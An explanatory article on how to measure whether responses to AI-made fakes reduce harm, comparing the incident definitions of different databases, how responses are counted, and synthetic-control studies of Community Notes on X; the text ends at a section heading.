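# Measuring whether responses to AI misinformation incidents reduce harm

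## What a response to a fake can change

An AI misinformation incident is a documented case in which false content made or altered with AI circulated and caused harm, or could have caused it. Examples include a phone call that uses a cloned voice to beg a pensioner for money, and footage of a bombing that never happened. A response is any action taken once a fake has begun to spread, such as a fact-checker publishing a correction, a platform labeling or deleting the post, or the person in the video denying it. It is usually easy to find out whether somebody responded, but much harder to establish whether the response reduced the harm. The answer depends on what each kind of response acts on.

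### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database is one of several public catalogues of AI incidents. Its guide for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. For fakes, the guide also requires real-world use or distribution, such as circulating a video to defraud investors. The database normally excludes clearly labelled satire, and it includes a misleading political meme only if a source documents a bad consequence.

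Near harm covers cases in which something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a narrower definition. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and classifies near misses as "AI hazards". The interrupted bank transfer, an incident under the other scheme, is therefore a hazard under this one. The difference matters for judging responses because a list limited to actual harm would leave out the fakes that somebody caught in time.

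One fake can also cause several kinds of harm at once. Perset and Aranda classify misinformation and damage to a person's reputation as breaches of fundamental rights, but financial loss and damage to a company's reputation as harm to property. Harm to an election falls under critical infrastructure in some countries and under harm to communities in others.

### The kinds of response

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, with overlaid text that placed the scene in the Israeli city of Haifa. The post drew more than 700,000 views. The case comes from *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, Facebook's owner. The ruling covers nearly every kind of response to a fake, though most of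 them did not happen in this case.

Atherton and McGregor count any concrete action taken because of an incident, including fines and lawsuits, as a response. The responses below are limited to those that act on the fake, its audience or the account behind it.

A debunk is a published correction that explains why a specific claim or piece of media is false. Fact-checking organisations and news agencies write most debunks, and an official statement from a government or from the person in the video can serve a similar purpose. A debunk appears on its publisher's own pages, so it reaches viewers of the fake only if they look for it or a platform connects it to the post. The news agency Agence France-Presse debunked a video from TikTok that was very similar to the Haifa video, but Meta never connected a debunk to the Haifa post.

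A platform attaches an AI label to a post to identify its content as made or altered with AI, often relying on the uploader to disclose this. Under Meta's *Labeling AI Content* policy, the "AI Info" label appears when software detects standard signals in a file or when the uploader discloses the use of AI. At the time of the ruling, automatic detection worked only for still images, so a video got this label only if its uploader disclosed the use of AI. European practice also relies on uploaders. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes upload toggles and disclosure fields through which users declare AI content. Meta's in-house staff can also apply a stronger "High Risk AI" label by hand to posts that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. The Board concluded that the Haifa video should have carried this label. Neither label automatically reduces how many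 people see a post, although someone who tries to reshare it may get a pop-up warning. Some Board members wanted the stronger label to reduce distribution as well.

A fact-check label marks a claim that fact-checkers have judged false or misleading. Outside the United States, Meta relies on independent organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* page, the company labels posts that they rate False, Altered or Partly False, and shows those posts to fewer people. It generally labels posts rated "Missing Context" without limiting their distribution. A fact-check label on Meta therefore often comes with a demotion, and either could cause a later fall in views. Meta also penalises accounts that repeatedly share such material, according to its *Penalties for sharing fact checked content* (2024). The Haifa video entered the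 fact-checkers' queue on the day it was posted, but no one reviewed it because Meta flags more posts than its fact-checkers can review.

People easily confuse AI labels with fact-check labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) takes up a distinction by Wittenberg and colleagues between process-based labels, which describe how content was made, and harm-based labels, which concern its potential to mislead. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin Prison in Tehran that forensic analysts later judged likely to be AI-generated. The strike was real, so an AI label on the video would probably have been accurate, but a "false" verdict on the claim that Israel had hit the prison would have been wrong. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes the reverse case, miscaptioned content, in which authentic footage appears in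 a misleading context. The claim is then false, but an AI label doesn't apply. Some of Meta's categories mix the two kinds of label, since "Altered" is a fact-checker's verdict about how an image was made and "High Risk AI" combines AI origin with a judgment about deception.

A community note is a correction that users write. Ordinary readers see it under a post only after raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X, formerly Twitter, introduced the system in 2021, and Meta adopted a version in the United States when it ended its fact-checking programme there. A note may address the origin of an image, the truth of the claim or both. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, each note must link to a source and can be at most 500 characters long. Meta does not reduce the reach of a post with a note or penalise its author, and X takes no action against a post because of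 a note alone.

A takedown is a platform's removal of a post or account. Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, and the Board agreed that the Haifa video did not meet that threshold. Meta has also moved away from removing AI fakes in particular. An analysis from Loyola University Chicago compared versions of its policy and found that in July 2024 the company moved the passage on manipulated media from the content it removes to the content it labels. The Haifa video eventually came down for a different reason. After the Board asked who ran the page, Meta disabled three administrators' accounts for breaking its rules on identity and spam, which also removed the page and its posts.

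### From exposure to damage

A fake does most of its harm in four steps. People see it, and analysts measure this exposure in views or in reach, the number of different people who saw it. Some of those people believe it. Some believers then act, by sending money, staying home on election day or sharing the post. Those acts cause damage, such as lost savings or an injury. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* describes belief as leading to attitude, then intention, then behaviour, so a person can hold a false belief for years without acting on it.

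In the simplest case the expected damage is a product:

damage = people exposed × share who believe × share of believers who act × average damage per act

If a response halves one factor and leaves the rest unchanged, it halves the damage. In practice the factors are correlated. For example, a fake's first viewers may be the poster's own followers, who are more likely to believe it than strangers are. A response that keeps the video from later, more sceptical viewers would then prevent many views but little damage.

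Takedowns and demotions affect exposure to a fake. Debunks, notes, AI labels and fact-check labels mainly affect belief, though different parts of it. *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) treats the credibility of the picture and belief in the claim as separate outcomes. Someone may accept that a picture of a flood was AI-generated and still think that the town flooded. An AI label addresses the picture, whereas a fact-check label can also address the claim.

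Fewer responses affect the later steps between a fake and the harm it causes. Some interrupt an action, as when a pop-up appears before someone reshares a post or a bank employee stops a transfer. Others, such as a refund or an apology, can repair part of the damage afterward.

Viewers' actions can also increase exposure, because sharing a video shows it to more people. A label that persuades viewers not to share a video can therefore reduce its audience even if the platform doesn't change how it distributes the video.

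Correcting the original post does little about harm that doesn't depend on people believing that post. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false story can spread to people who never saw its first version. It also argues that a falsehood can do harm even when people see through it. For example, a voter who recognises an opponent's lie may think worse of the whole opposing party.

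### Viewers who have seen the fake and viewers who have not

A response can help people who have not yet seen a fake by keeping it from them or attaching a warning to it. People the fake has already deceived need a correction that reaches them and is strong enough to change their minds. Even a good correction may fall short because of what psychologists call the continued-influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes this effect as the lasting influence of information on memory, reasoning and decisions after an explicit retraction.

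The responses serve these two people very differently.

| Response | Someone yet to see the fake | Someone already deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Debunk | Helps if they read it first, or if a platform links it to the post | Can correct the belief if it reaches them |
| AI label | Casts doubt on the picture at first sight | No help unless they see the post again |
| Fact-check label | Warns about the claim; on Meta, a demotion may also keep the post out of their feed | Meta notifies people who shared the post |
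| Community note | Adds context at first sight, once raters agree | Meta notifies some people who reposted, commented or asked for a note |
| Takedown | Prevents exposure to that copy | Leaves the belief alone and removes the place where a correction could have stood |

Meta's notices go to people who interacted with the post. A person who watched the Haifa video, believed it and scrolled on would probably have received none, even if fact-checkers had rated it the next morning. Delay therefore limits what a response can do, because with each hour more people move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one, where most responses offer less. Meta's staff reviewed the Haifa video only after the Board had taken the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

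### The counterfactual

A response to a fake reduced harm if the fake did less harm than it would have done had nobody responded. Tay and colleagues describe causation as the difference between a world that contains the supposed cause and a world that is the same except that the cause is absent. The world without the response is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

Suppose a fake video goes up on a Monday and draws 640,000 views that day, 240,000 on Tuesday, 90,000 on Wednesday and 30,000 on Thursday, a million in all. The platform labels it at the end of Thursday, after which it draws another 6,000 views and then none.

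The fall in views after the label doesn't show how many views the label prevented. Most posts fade within days whatever anyone does, and this one was already getting roughly a third as many views each day as the day before. If that trend had continued without the label, the video would have gathered about 15,000 more views, and the label would have prevented some 9,000 of them, less than one per cent of its lifetime views. But suppose a celebrity with five million followers was about to share the video on Friday, saw the label and decided not to. The label would then have prevented a second wave that might have been larger than the first, even though the recorded views would be the same.

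Comparing a labelled video with a similar one that received no label gives some evidence of the label's effect. But reviewers tend to pick out posts that are spreading fast or look dangerous, so labelled and unlabelled fakes differ before anyone attaches a label. Withholding labels at random would remove that difference, but would mean knowingly leaving some fakes unmarked. Overlapping responses are another problem. If a debunk, a note and a demotion arrive on the same afternoon, researchers cannot tell from the view counts over time how much each contributed.

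The same difficulty arises at each later link in the chain. Several commenters under the Haifa video wrote that it was AI-generated, without a label to prompt them. If Meta had labelled it, a survey would have counted those people among the viewers who didn't believe the video, and the label would have mistakenly received some of the credit. The problem is worse for damage, because a fake is seldom the only cause. Tay and colleagues compare misinformation and a person's existing distrust to a match and oxygen, which are both needed to start a fire.

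### Four views of what to measure

No one can observe what would have happened without a response, so people who assess responses rely mostly on proxy measures, which are easily measured outcomes that stand in for the harm itself. They disagree about which one to use. Editors of incident databases tend to look at whether anyone responded, which public sources often show. Researchers who study platforms count the views or shares the fake gathered after the response. Psychologists test what viewers believed after seeing the correction. Fraud investigators, and others whose work is to count losses, look at the damage that followed.

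## Recording whether anyone responded

People who run incident databases have good reason to record first whether the party responsible for an incident responded to it at all, because a response can't reduce harm if nobody made it. Editors of the AI Incident Database have recorded this since 2023, and researchers have since counted the responses in it and in two similar catalogues.

### How the AI Incident Database first defined a response

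The idea came from computer security, where organisations that are attacked often share what happened so that others can protect themselves. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, announced a form through which companies involved in an AI incident could do the same. The database also gained a column listing responses beside each organisation's name, and its staff planned to publicly credit companies that used the form.

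The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* limits the term to a public, official reply from a company, organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the AI system. Such a reply typically explains:

- what happened
- why it happened
- what the responsible party has done, or is going to do, to remedy the incident and prevent another.

The third item covers plans as well as completed actions, so a promise can satisfy it.

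One of the database's examples involves misinformation from a network of fake accounts linked to The BL, a US-based media outlet. The accounts used AI-generated faces as profile photos and pushed political narratives on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook announced that it had removed 610 accounts, 89 pages and 156 groups that originated in Vietnam and the United States, along with a smaller network from Georgia. Although Facebook had not made the faces or run the accounts, the editors accepted its announcement as a response because they held that a platform has a duty to protect its users from such campaigns. They noted, however, that Facebook gave no details of how it would prevent a repeat.

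Two other gaps matter more for judging harm. The number of accounts removed measures how much Facebook did, but gives little indication of how many people had already read and believed the posts. Facebook also said it removed the accounts for coordinated behaviour, not for what they posted, so readers could not tell from the removals which posts were false.

### The case for a yes-or-no flag

A flag that records only whether the responsible party responded takes little work to fill in. An editor needs one public document, whereas platforms usually hold the view counts and measuring beliefs requires a survey. A second editor can check the entry by opening the same document. The same flag also applies to a cloned voice, a fake bombing video and a runaway robot, so anyone can compare companies, countries or years.

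Above all, a flag lets readers see that a company has still not responded, which newspapers rarely report. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined incidents in which government bodies' AI systems harmed the public, including several wrongful arrests, and found only one tagged response. They argue that unchallenged harms may come to seem normal.

The flag could also help estimate the most that responses could have reduced total harm. Suppose a database holds 1,000 fakes that would each have done the same amount of harm without a response, and somebody responded to 60 of them. Even if each response had prevented all the harm from its fake, total harm would have been only 6% lower. Experiments showing that debunks or labels work well could not raise that limit. But the limit holds only if every "no" means that nobody responded and the 60 fakes would have been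 no more harmful than the rest.

### What editors tagged

Richards and her co-authors downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, most of them news articles. Editors had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents as responses. Of those incidents, 25 had one tagged report each and one had 28. Among incidents added since the tagging began, 5.8% had a tagged response.

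The researchers then read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, among them Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The database's staff had hoped that companies would submit responses themselves, but none appeared to have done so. Many of the other reports quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame a supplier or the user. The rest recorded reactions from people who were not responsible for the incident, such as victims, campaigners and legislators. A "yes" in the database therefore usually meant that a news article had described somebody's reaction.

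A "no" is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the company said nothing or that the search ended before the company said anything. A small number of volunteers and editors submit most of the reports. One of them told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The 5.8% is therefore a poor basis for the ceiling described above.

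### When nobody knows who made the fake

The original definition assumes that someone can name the developer or the deployer. Neither was known in 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. Four fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio of real people. Anonymous accounts had shared most of these deepfakes on social media.

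These incidents made up 29% of those with a tagged response, about three times their share of the database, even though nobody is there to answer. Roughly 14 of some 90 had a response, or 15%, against about 4% of the rest. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and operated the system were underrepresented, making up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response. Fourteen incidents are few, and editors may simply have collected more articles about the most controversial cases. But the researchers offer a plausible explanation, that victims and their supporters turned to lawmakers because the victims had no one to hold to account.

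The clearest example comes from a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-generated nude images of female students circulated in 2023. Editors tagged 21 responses:

- The first was a letter in which one parent urged others to organise.
- The principal promised to raise awareness, and the police opened an investigation but recovered no images.
- A 14-year-old student who said she was one of more than 30 girls affected founded a charity for victims and met lawmakers in Washington.
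- New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill.

This record is far more informative than a company's apology would have been, but it doesn't establish whether the images stopped circulating in the private group chats where students and staff reportedly saw them. A new law might protect later victims but could do little for the girls in Westfield.

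Whether the AI-generated Haifa video received a response depends on whose responses count. The original definition counted only responses from whoever made the video or ran the Facebook page. Meta disabled the administrators' accounts, but that would count only under the reasoning the editors applied to The BL. Agence France-Presse's debunk of the very similar TikTok video would not count, because the agency had neither made nor posted the fake.

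Atherton and McGregor have since removed this restriction by accepting any concrete action, whoever takes it. Actions by fact-checkers, courts and platforms now count, which suits anonymous fakes much better. But almost every incident that reaches the news will then count as having some response.

### The same question, very different answers

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a broad definition of a response and found at least one in 71% of incident entries. They took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Using one news article per entry, they prompted a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every step that anyone had taken after the incident to contain, investigate, remedy or acknowledge it. This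 yielded at least one step for 6,902 entries. The researchers lost nine of these to a formatting error and sorted the remaining 6,893 into the AI Risk Response Taxonomy. The taxonomy has 32 subcategories and extends an earlier list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by adding court action, regulation, compensation, product restrictions and denial.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, asked a narrower question about 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC. They counted public statements by the party responsible for the harm separately from other actions, and again a language model did most of the sorting. The table compares the three studies' results.

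| Database | What counted as a response | Incidents with one |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A report that editors had tagged as a response | 48 of 962 (5%) |
| AI Incident Database, larger copy | Any step after the incident, as reported in one article | 1,136 of 1,200 (95%) |
| AIAAIC | A public statement by the responsible party | 541 of 1,060 (51%) |
| AIAAIC, larger copy | Any step after the incident, as reported in one article | 1,218 of 1,478 (82%) |
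| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Any step after the incident, as reported in one article | 4,548 of 7,027 (65%) |

Two counts of responses in the AI Incident Database gave rates of 5% and 95%. They used copies of the database from different dates, but the 238 extra incidents in one copy could not produce a gap that large. Most of the gap must come from differences in the definition of a response and in the counting method.

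The 95% is no better as a measure of how well the world responds to AI incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues checked a sample of 100 entries with a second language model, which rated 87% of the extracted steps as faithful to the article and all 26 findings of "no mitigation" as correct. The extraction was therefore fairly accurate, but many of the extracted steps would not reduce anyone's harm. In one entry, an engineer interrupted a company event in protest, and the extracted steps were that the engineer was removed from the hall and that an executive replied, "I heard your protest, thank you." In another, most of the steps were general advice to users, such as checking a website's address before trusting it.

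The OECD monitor's lower rate also doesn't prove that more of its incidents went unanswered. The model returned "no mitigation" even for articles that described no AI incident. The researchers also used only the first article linked to each incident, so they would have missed a platform that acted a week later.

None of the taxonomy's 32 subcategory names refers to a debunk, a label or a community note. The taxonomy mainly describes what organisations do about their own AI systems and what courts and regulators do to those organisations, so a fact-checker's correction of an anonymous video has no obvious place in it.

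### Denials, statements and promises

The responsible party's answer may be a denial. When a lawsuit blamed Tesla's driving software for a crash, the company released vehicle logs that suggested driver error. Xiao and colleagues put this in the same category as apologies and explanations, which was the most common of their ten, at 51% of incidents. Removal of content or recall of a product occurred in 11%, and compensation in 6%. A flag that accepts any official statement would therefore be positive in many incidents where the victims received nothing.

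These percentages rely on a language model that agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample, and on news articles, which miss whatever companies do privately. The 11% also covers very different events, including a recall of about 50,000 Tesla cars, so it is not an estimate of how often platforms take down fakes. Still, the gap between verbal responses and remedies is too large for coding errors to explain.

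Popchanovska and colleagues handle denial differently, giving it its own category and treating it as something that can prolong harm by delaying corrective action. The category appears in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries, depending on the database. It is meant to include avoidance, such as a company's failure to reply, but the researchers expect it to be undercounted because silence seldom produces an article. This weakens the best argument for the flag, since a database built from news can record a denial much more easily than a failure to reply.

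Promises create the opposite problem because they are easy to record but hard to follow up. The technology site CNET published AI-written articles that contained factual errors, and eventually corrected more than half of them. In January 2023 its managers told staff that they would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February they were reportedly preparing to use the tool again. An editor who had entered "yes" in January would have recorded the announcement correctly, but the entry would have been misleading about what followed. Popchanovska and colleagues did not try to separate announced steps from completed ones, which would have required later reporting on each incident.

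They state that their taxonomy records which responses the press reported, and does not establish that anyone carried them out or that the responses reduced harm. They leave effectiveness to future work, and suggest linking each type of response to outcomes such as how long the harm lasted.

### What the databases record today

Atherton and McGregor's short procedure for editing ordinary submissions to the AI Incident Database has eight fields for each incident: title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, implicated systems and editor's note. None is specifically for responses. Editors may mention an immediate, important response in the description, which is usually about 500 characters long, and they can attach responses after publishing the incident. They may also add a dated note on a later development, such as a correction or an investigation, and briefly describe its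 consequence.

That note is the closest the procedure comes to recording what a response achieved. But it is optional, and the guide tells editors to use the field sparingly, so a missing note doesn't show whether a response achieved anything.

Under the guide, editors no longer record the source of an anonymous fake as an "unknown actor". They enter a role that the evidence supports, such as scammers or deepfake creators. A platform that carried the fake is listed under implicated systems, and as a deployer only if it operated the AI. This keeps the record accurate about who caused the harm, but a search for responses by developers and deployers would miss the platform's takedown.

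Entries in AIAAIC have attributes for consequences and responses, along with a written summary. The OECD's monitor relies on automation and, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Popchanovska and colleagues list mitigation actions among the details it records for each incident. Because the monitor also depends on news coverage, a missing response may mean that nobody responded or that the news didn't report it.

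The OECD has also drawn up a standard for governments that want to collect incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) contains 29 criteria, narrowed from 88 candidates. Its stated aims are to understand incidents, identify high-risk systems, assess risks and evaluate the effects of AI on people and the planet, but they do not include finding out which responses work.

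Comparisons between databases, or between years in one database, are therefore risky. Definitions of an incident differ, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, none of which editors have applied to every record.

The choice of cases also changes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, including 27 scams and 25 political or influence operations. Many of the political ones come from Kosovo, because Atherton chose to work backwards through local coverage there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. They can also distort response rates. If Kosovo's newspapers seldom report what platforms do about a fake, the database's response rate for 2026 will fall even if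 no platform has changed its behaviour.

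## Judging a response by how far the fake spreads afterwards

Researchers who study platforms usually judge a response successful if fewer people see and share the fake than would have without it. This measure, exposure, is a reasonable stand-in for harm as long as later viewers are as likely as earlier ones to believe the fake and act on it. It is also convenient, because platforms count views and shares continuously and researchers can compare the counts before and after a response.

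Most of the evidence concerns Community Notes on X. X publishes the notes that users propose, the ratings they receive and the code that determines which notes ordinary readers see. Outsiders can therefore work out when each note appeared and which posts had a proposed note that never appeared.

### Finding a comparison for each post

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) examined 237,677 posts on X for which users had written notes. The median post whose note was displayed had 432 reposts within 36 hours, compared with 258 for the median post whose note was not. Popular posts attract more raters, so their notes probably have a better chance of appearing, and the difference doesn't mean that notes help fakes spread.

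Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, dealt with this problem by building a separate comparison for each post. Between 16 March and 23 June 2023 they tracked 40,078 posts that had a proposed note, and requested each post's views, likes, replies and reposts from X every five minutes for three weeks. X displayed a note under 6,757 of these posts, or 17%. The other 33,321 posts, whose notes never won enough agreement among raters to be shown to ordinary readers, served as "donors" for the comparisons.

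For each post with a displayed note, the researchers:

1. took its history up to the moment the note appeared, using at most the last 12 hours
2. picked the 1,000 donors that most resembled it over that period
3. calculated a weight for each donor so that the weighted average followed the post's history as closely as possible, including its views, likes, replies, reposts and chains of resharing
4. kept those weights fixed and followed the weighted average for 48 hours after the note.

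The weighted average is called a synthetic control, and it estimates how many views the post would have had without the note. Suppose a post had 100,000 views at noon and 160,000 at four o'clock, when its note appeared. Donor A had 80,000 and 130,000 at the same points, and donor B had 140,000 and 220,000. Two thirds of A plus one third of B gives 100,000 and 160,000. If A reaches 190,000 views two days later and B reaches 310,000, the same weighted average gives 230,000. If the post with the note has only 220,000, the note prevented an estimated 10,000 views.

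This method works only if the post would have kept pace with its synthetic control without a note. Slaughter and his colleagues checked this with a placebo test, in which they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than its recorded time. They rebuilt the controls from the data up to that earlier time and looked for a gap during the hour before the real note, which the note could not have caused. The average differences were 0.3 reposts and about 1,000 views per post, on posts with millions of views, and neither was significantly different from zero.

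### What changed after the notes appeared

Two days after their notes appeared, the posts averaged 2.73 million views, against 2.89 million for their synthetic controls. Slaughter and colleagues report this difference of about 160,000 views both as 13.5% of the views that would have arrived after the note and as 5.5% of all the views the posts would have had. For reposts, the corresponding figures are 46.1% and 11.6%.

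Views probably fell much less than reposts because X doesn't hide a post that has a note. The note mainly affects whether readers repost, and many people see the post without anyone reposting it to them. Chains of reposts also shortened by more than the drop in reposts would explain. This is consistent with the note having a larger effect on people who saw the post through someone else's repost than on the author's own followers. If followers are also the people most likely to believe the post, harm would fall by less than views.

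These counts may understate a note's benefit in one way and overstate it in another. People who saw a post after its note appeared usually saw the note too, so their views were probably less harmful than earlier ones, but they count the same. Slaughter and his co-authors also point out that some readers may have stopped reposting because they didn't want to be seen endorsing a disputed post, while still believing it.

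Notes may work better on fakes made with AI than on the average misleading post. They reduced reposts most where the people proposing them had selected altered media or misleading satire as a reason the post was misleading. Notes cut later reposts by 50.7% for posts with one image and 45.6% for posts with one video, but by 37.9% for posts with only text. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal. "Altered media" also covers ordinary photo editing, and the data come from spring 2023, when convincing AI video was much rarer.

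The estimated effects vary widely between posts. They suggest that 43% of posts gained views because of their note and that 33% gained reposts. Much of this may be error, since an imprecise method would show gains for about half of all posts even if notes did nothing. But some of the gains may be real. Posts that waited more than 47 hours for a note received 13.6% more new views than their controls over the next two days, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. An average reduction of 13.5% is therefore a poor guide to a note's effect on any one video.

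### Why 13.5% becomes 5.5%

The two percentages describe the same prevented views but divide them by different totals. Suppose a fake had B views before the response and would have had A more without it. If the response prevents a fraction r of the later views, it prevents r × A views. The fake would have had A + B views in all, so the response cuts that total by r × A ÷ (A + B). In words:

lifetime reduction = reduction after the response × share of exposure still to come

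In the data on X, the 160,000 prevented views were 13.5% of the views that would have come after the note, so those later views would have numbered about 1.18 million. That is 41% of the 2.89 million total, so the share of all views prevented was 13.5% × 41%, or 5.5%. The other 1.7 million views had happened before the note. The same calculation works for the other measures.

| Measure | Reduction after the note | Share still to come | Lifetime reduction |
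|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 13.5% | 41% | 5.5% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 32% | 6.9% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 30% | 13.3% |
| Reposts | 46.1% | 25% | 11.6% |

"Lifetime" here means up to 48 hours after the note, which misses few views because most posts on X fade quickly.

The formula applies to any response. If X had deleted each of these posts when its note appeared, later views would have fallen by 100%, but lifetime views by only 41%. The formula also shows why early notes do better. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours cut later reposts by 49.6% and lifetime reposts by 24.9%, whereas notes that took more than 47 hours cut later reposts by 6.2% and lifetime reposts by 0.1%.

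The formula is exact for one post or for the combined total of many posts. It can be wrong for an average of the posts' individual percentages, because posts with early notes tend to have both a larger reduction and more exposure still to come. The table's figures come from average counts, so the most popular posts dominate them.

Someone deciding whether to attach a note to a post that is still spreading needs the reduction after the response, but judging how much a past response reduced harm requires the lifetime reduction. Quoting the first figure instead would make the response look several times more effective than it was.

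### Three results that seem to conflict

Researchers at X ran their own experiment while notes were still a pilot. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post than people who didn't. This result is about individual decisions and doesn't show how much less the post spread, because each person who doesn't share it also keeps others from seeing it and sharing it in turn.

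A small drop in each reader's likelihood of reposting can therefore produce a larger drop in total reposts. Suppose that, without a note, 100 more readers would repost a fake directly and each repost would lead to half of another on average. The total would be 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, which adds up to 200. If a note makes everyone 30% less likely to repost, 70 readers repost directly and each repost leads to 0.35 of another, for a total of about 108, or 46% fewer. The rate of one half is invented, but the example shows how the experiment's result can be consistent with Slaughter and his colleagues' estimate.

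The large study by Chuai and colleagues found a bigger fall. They paired posts that displayed notes with similar posts that didn't, and compared how reposting changed in each group. Notes reduced reposts over the following hours by 62.0%. JLU Giessen, the university of two of the researchers, has since given the figure as 61.2%. Part of the difference from 46.1% comes from the dates, as their monthly estimates for March to June 2023 ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%.

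An earlier study by some of the same researchers seems to contradict both results. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened when X made notes visible to everyone in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. The researchers had final retweet and like counts for 30,267 English-language tweets, but not the timing of each retweet.

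The US launch of notes on X had no significant effect on retweets when researchers compared misleading tweets directly with tweets that users had described as not misleading. After the launch, misleading tweets with notes that raters had found helpful received 35.5% fewer retweets, relative to misleading tweets with notes that raters had not found helpful. But the same comparison among the tweets described as not misleading, on which X showed no notes, found a fall of 39.5%, so something other than the notes probably caused both falls.

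That last comparison found no significant effect, but its margin of error for retweets after the US launch runs from a fall of about 41% to a rise of about 17%, so it can't rule out a lifetime reduction of 11.6%. The real reduction was probably smaller than that, because notes were less effective at first. Chuai and colleagues later estimated that notes reduced subsequent reposts by only 24.5% for posts from the first month. If a quarter of reposts were still to come when a note appeared, as in spring 2023, the lifetime reduction would have been about 6%. The team that studied the launch also suspected that notes came too late, since they took more than two days on average to appear.

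Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, call it curious that one team reported both a 61% reduction and no effect. The results differ mostly because the 61% reduction covers only reposts after the note, while the finding of no effect covers each tweet's total reposts.

Another of the team's tests is harder to reconcile with an 11.6% reduction. X displays a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, so the researchers compared tweets whose notes scored just above that threshold with tweets whose notes scored just below it. Tweets just above it had slightly more retweets, with a margin of error from 8% fewer to 48% more, which narrowly excludes an 11.6% reduction. For tweets posted after the worldwide launch, the range was 14% fewer to 46% more, which includes that reduction. The test is therefore weak evidence that lifetime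 reductions in those early months were below 11.6%, as the estimate of 6% would also suggest.

### Did the notes cause the fall?

Synthetic controls can match a post's history but not everything else about it. Raters who usually disagree will approve a note more readily for a plain falsehood, such as a doctored photo whose original someone has found, than for a disputed political claim. Plain falsehoods may also lose their appeal sooner even without a note, for instance because people expose them in the replies. If so, the donors (the posts without notes used for comparison) would keep spreading for longer than the noted posts would have without notes, and the method would exaggerate the effect of notes.

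Slaughter and colleagues tested this by restricting the donors to posts whose notes had come closer to being displayed, with scores above 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, and their conclusions did not change substantively. They also matched posts on the meaning of their text, which reduced the estimated number of prevented views by 9% or 14%, depending on the version. So differences in content may explain a little of the effect, but probably not most of it.

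An outside event could also cause both the note and the fall in engagement. A news agency might debunk a video, which convinces raters to approve a note and readers to stop sharing at the same time. The timing of the fall makes this less likely. In 2023, X typically took about an hour to display a note after the approval time in its public records. Likes, replies and reposts stayed close to the controls during that hour and started to fall only when readers could see the notes, whereas a news story would probably have reduced them sooner.

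The 46.1% estimate agrees with the monthly estimates from Chuai's team, which is reassuring because the two teams used different statistical methods. But both compared noted posts with posts whose proposed notes never appeared, so any bias from using that comparison group would affect both studies in the same direction.

Deleted posts cause a different error. According to the University of Rochester, a study involving its researchers found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with only a private note. In the data Chuai's team collected for the large study, authors had deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of the others. Slaughter and his co-authors required at least 48 hours of data after each note, so their estimates describe posts that stayed on X. Deletion prevents all later views, so leaving out deleted posts probably understates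 the effect of notes.

View counts were also incomplete. X never supplied any for 373 of the posts with notes, and for many others the counts started late or stopped early. The researchers had to estimate the effect on views from the remaining posts.

### What happens to the people who post fakes

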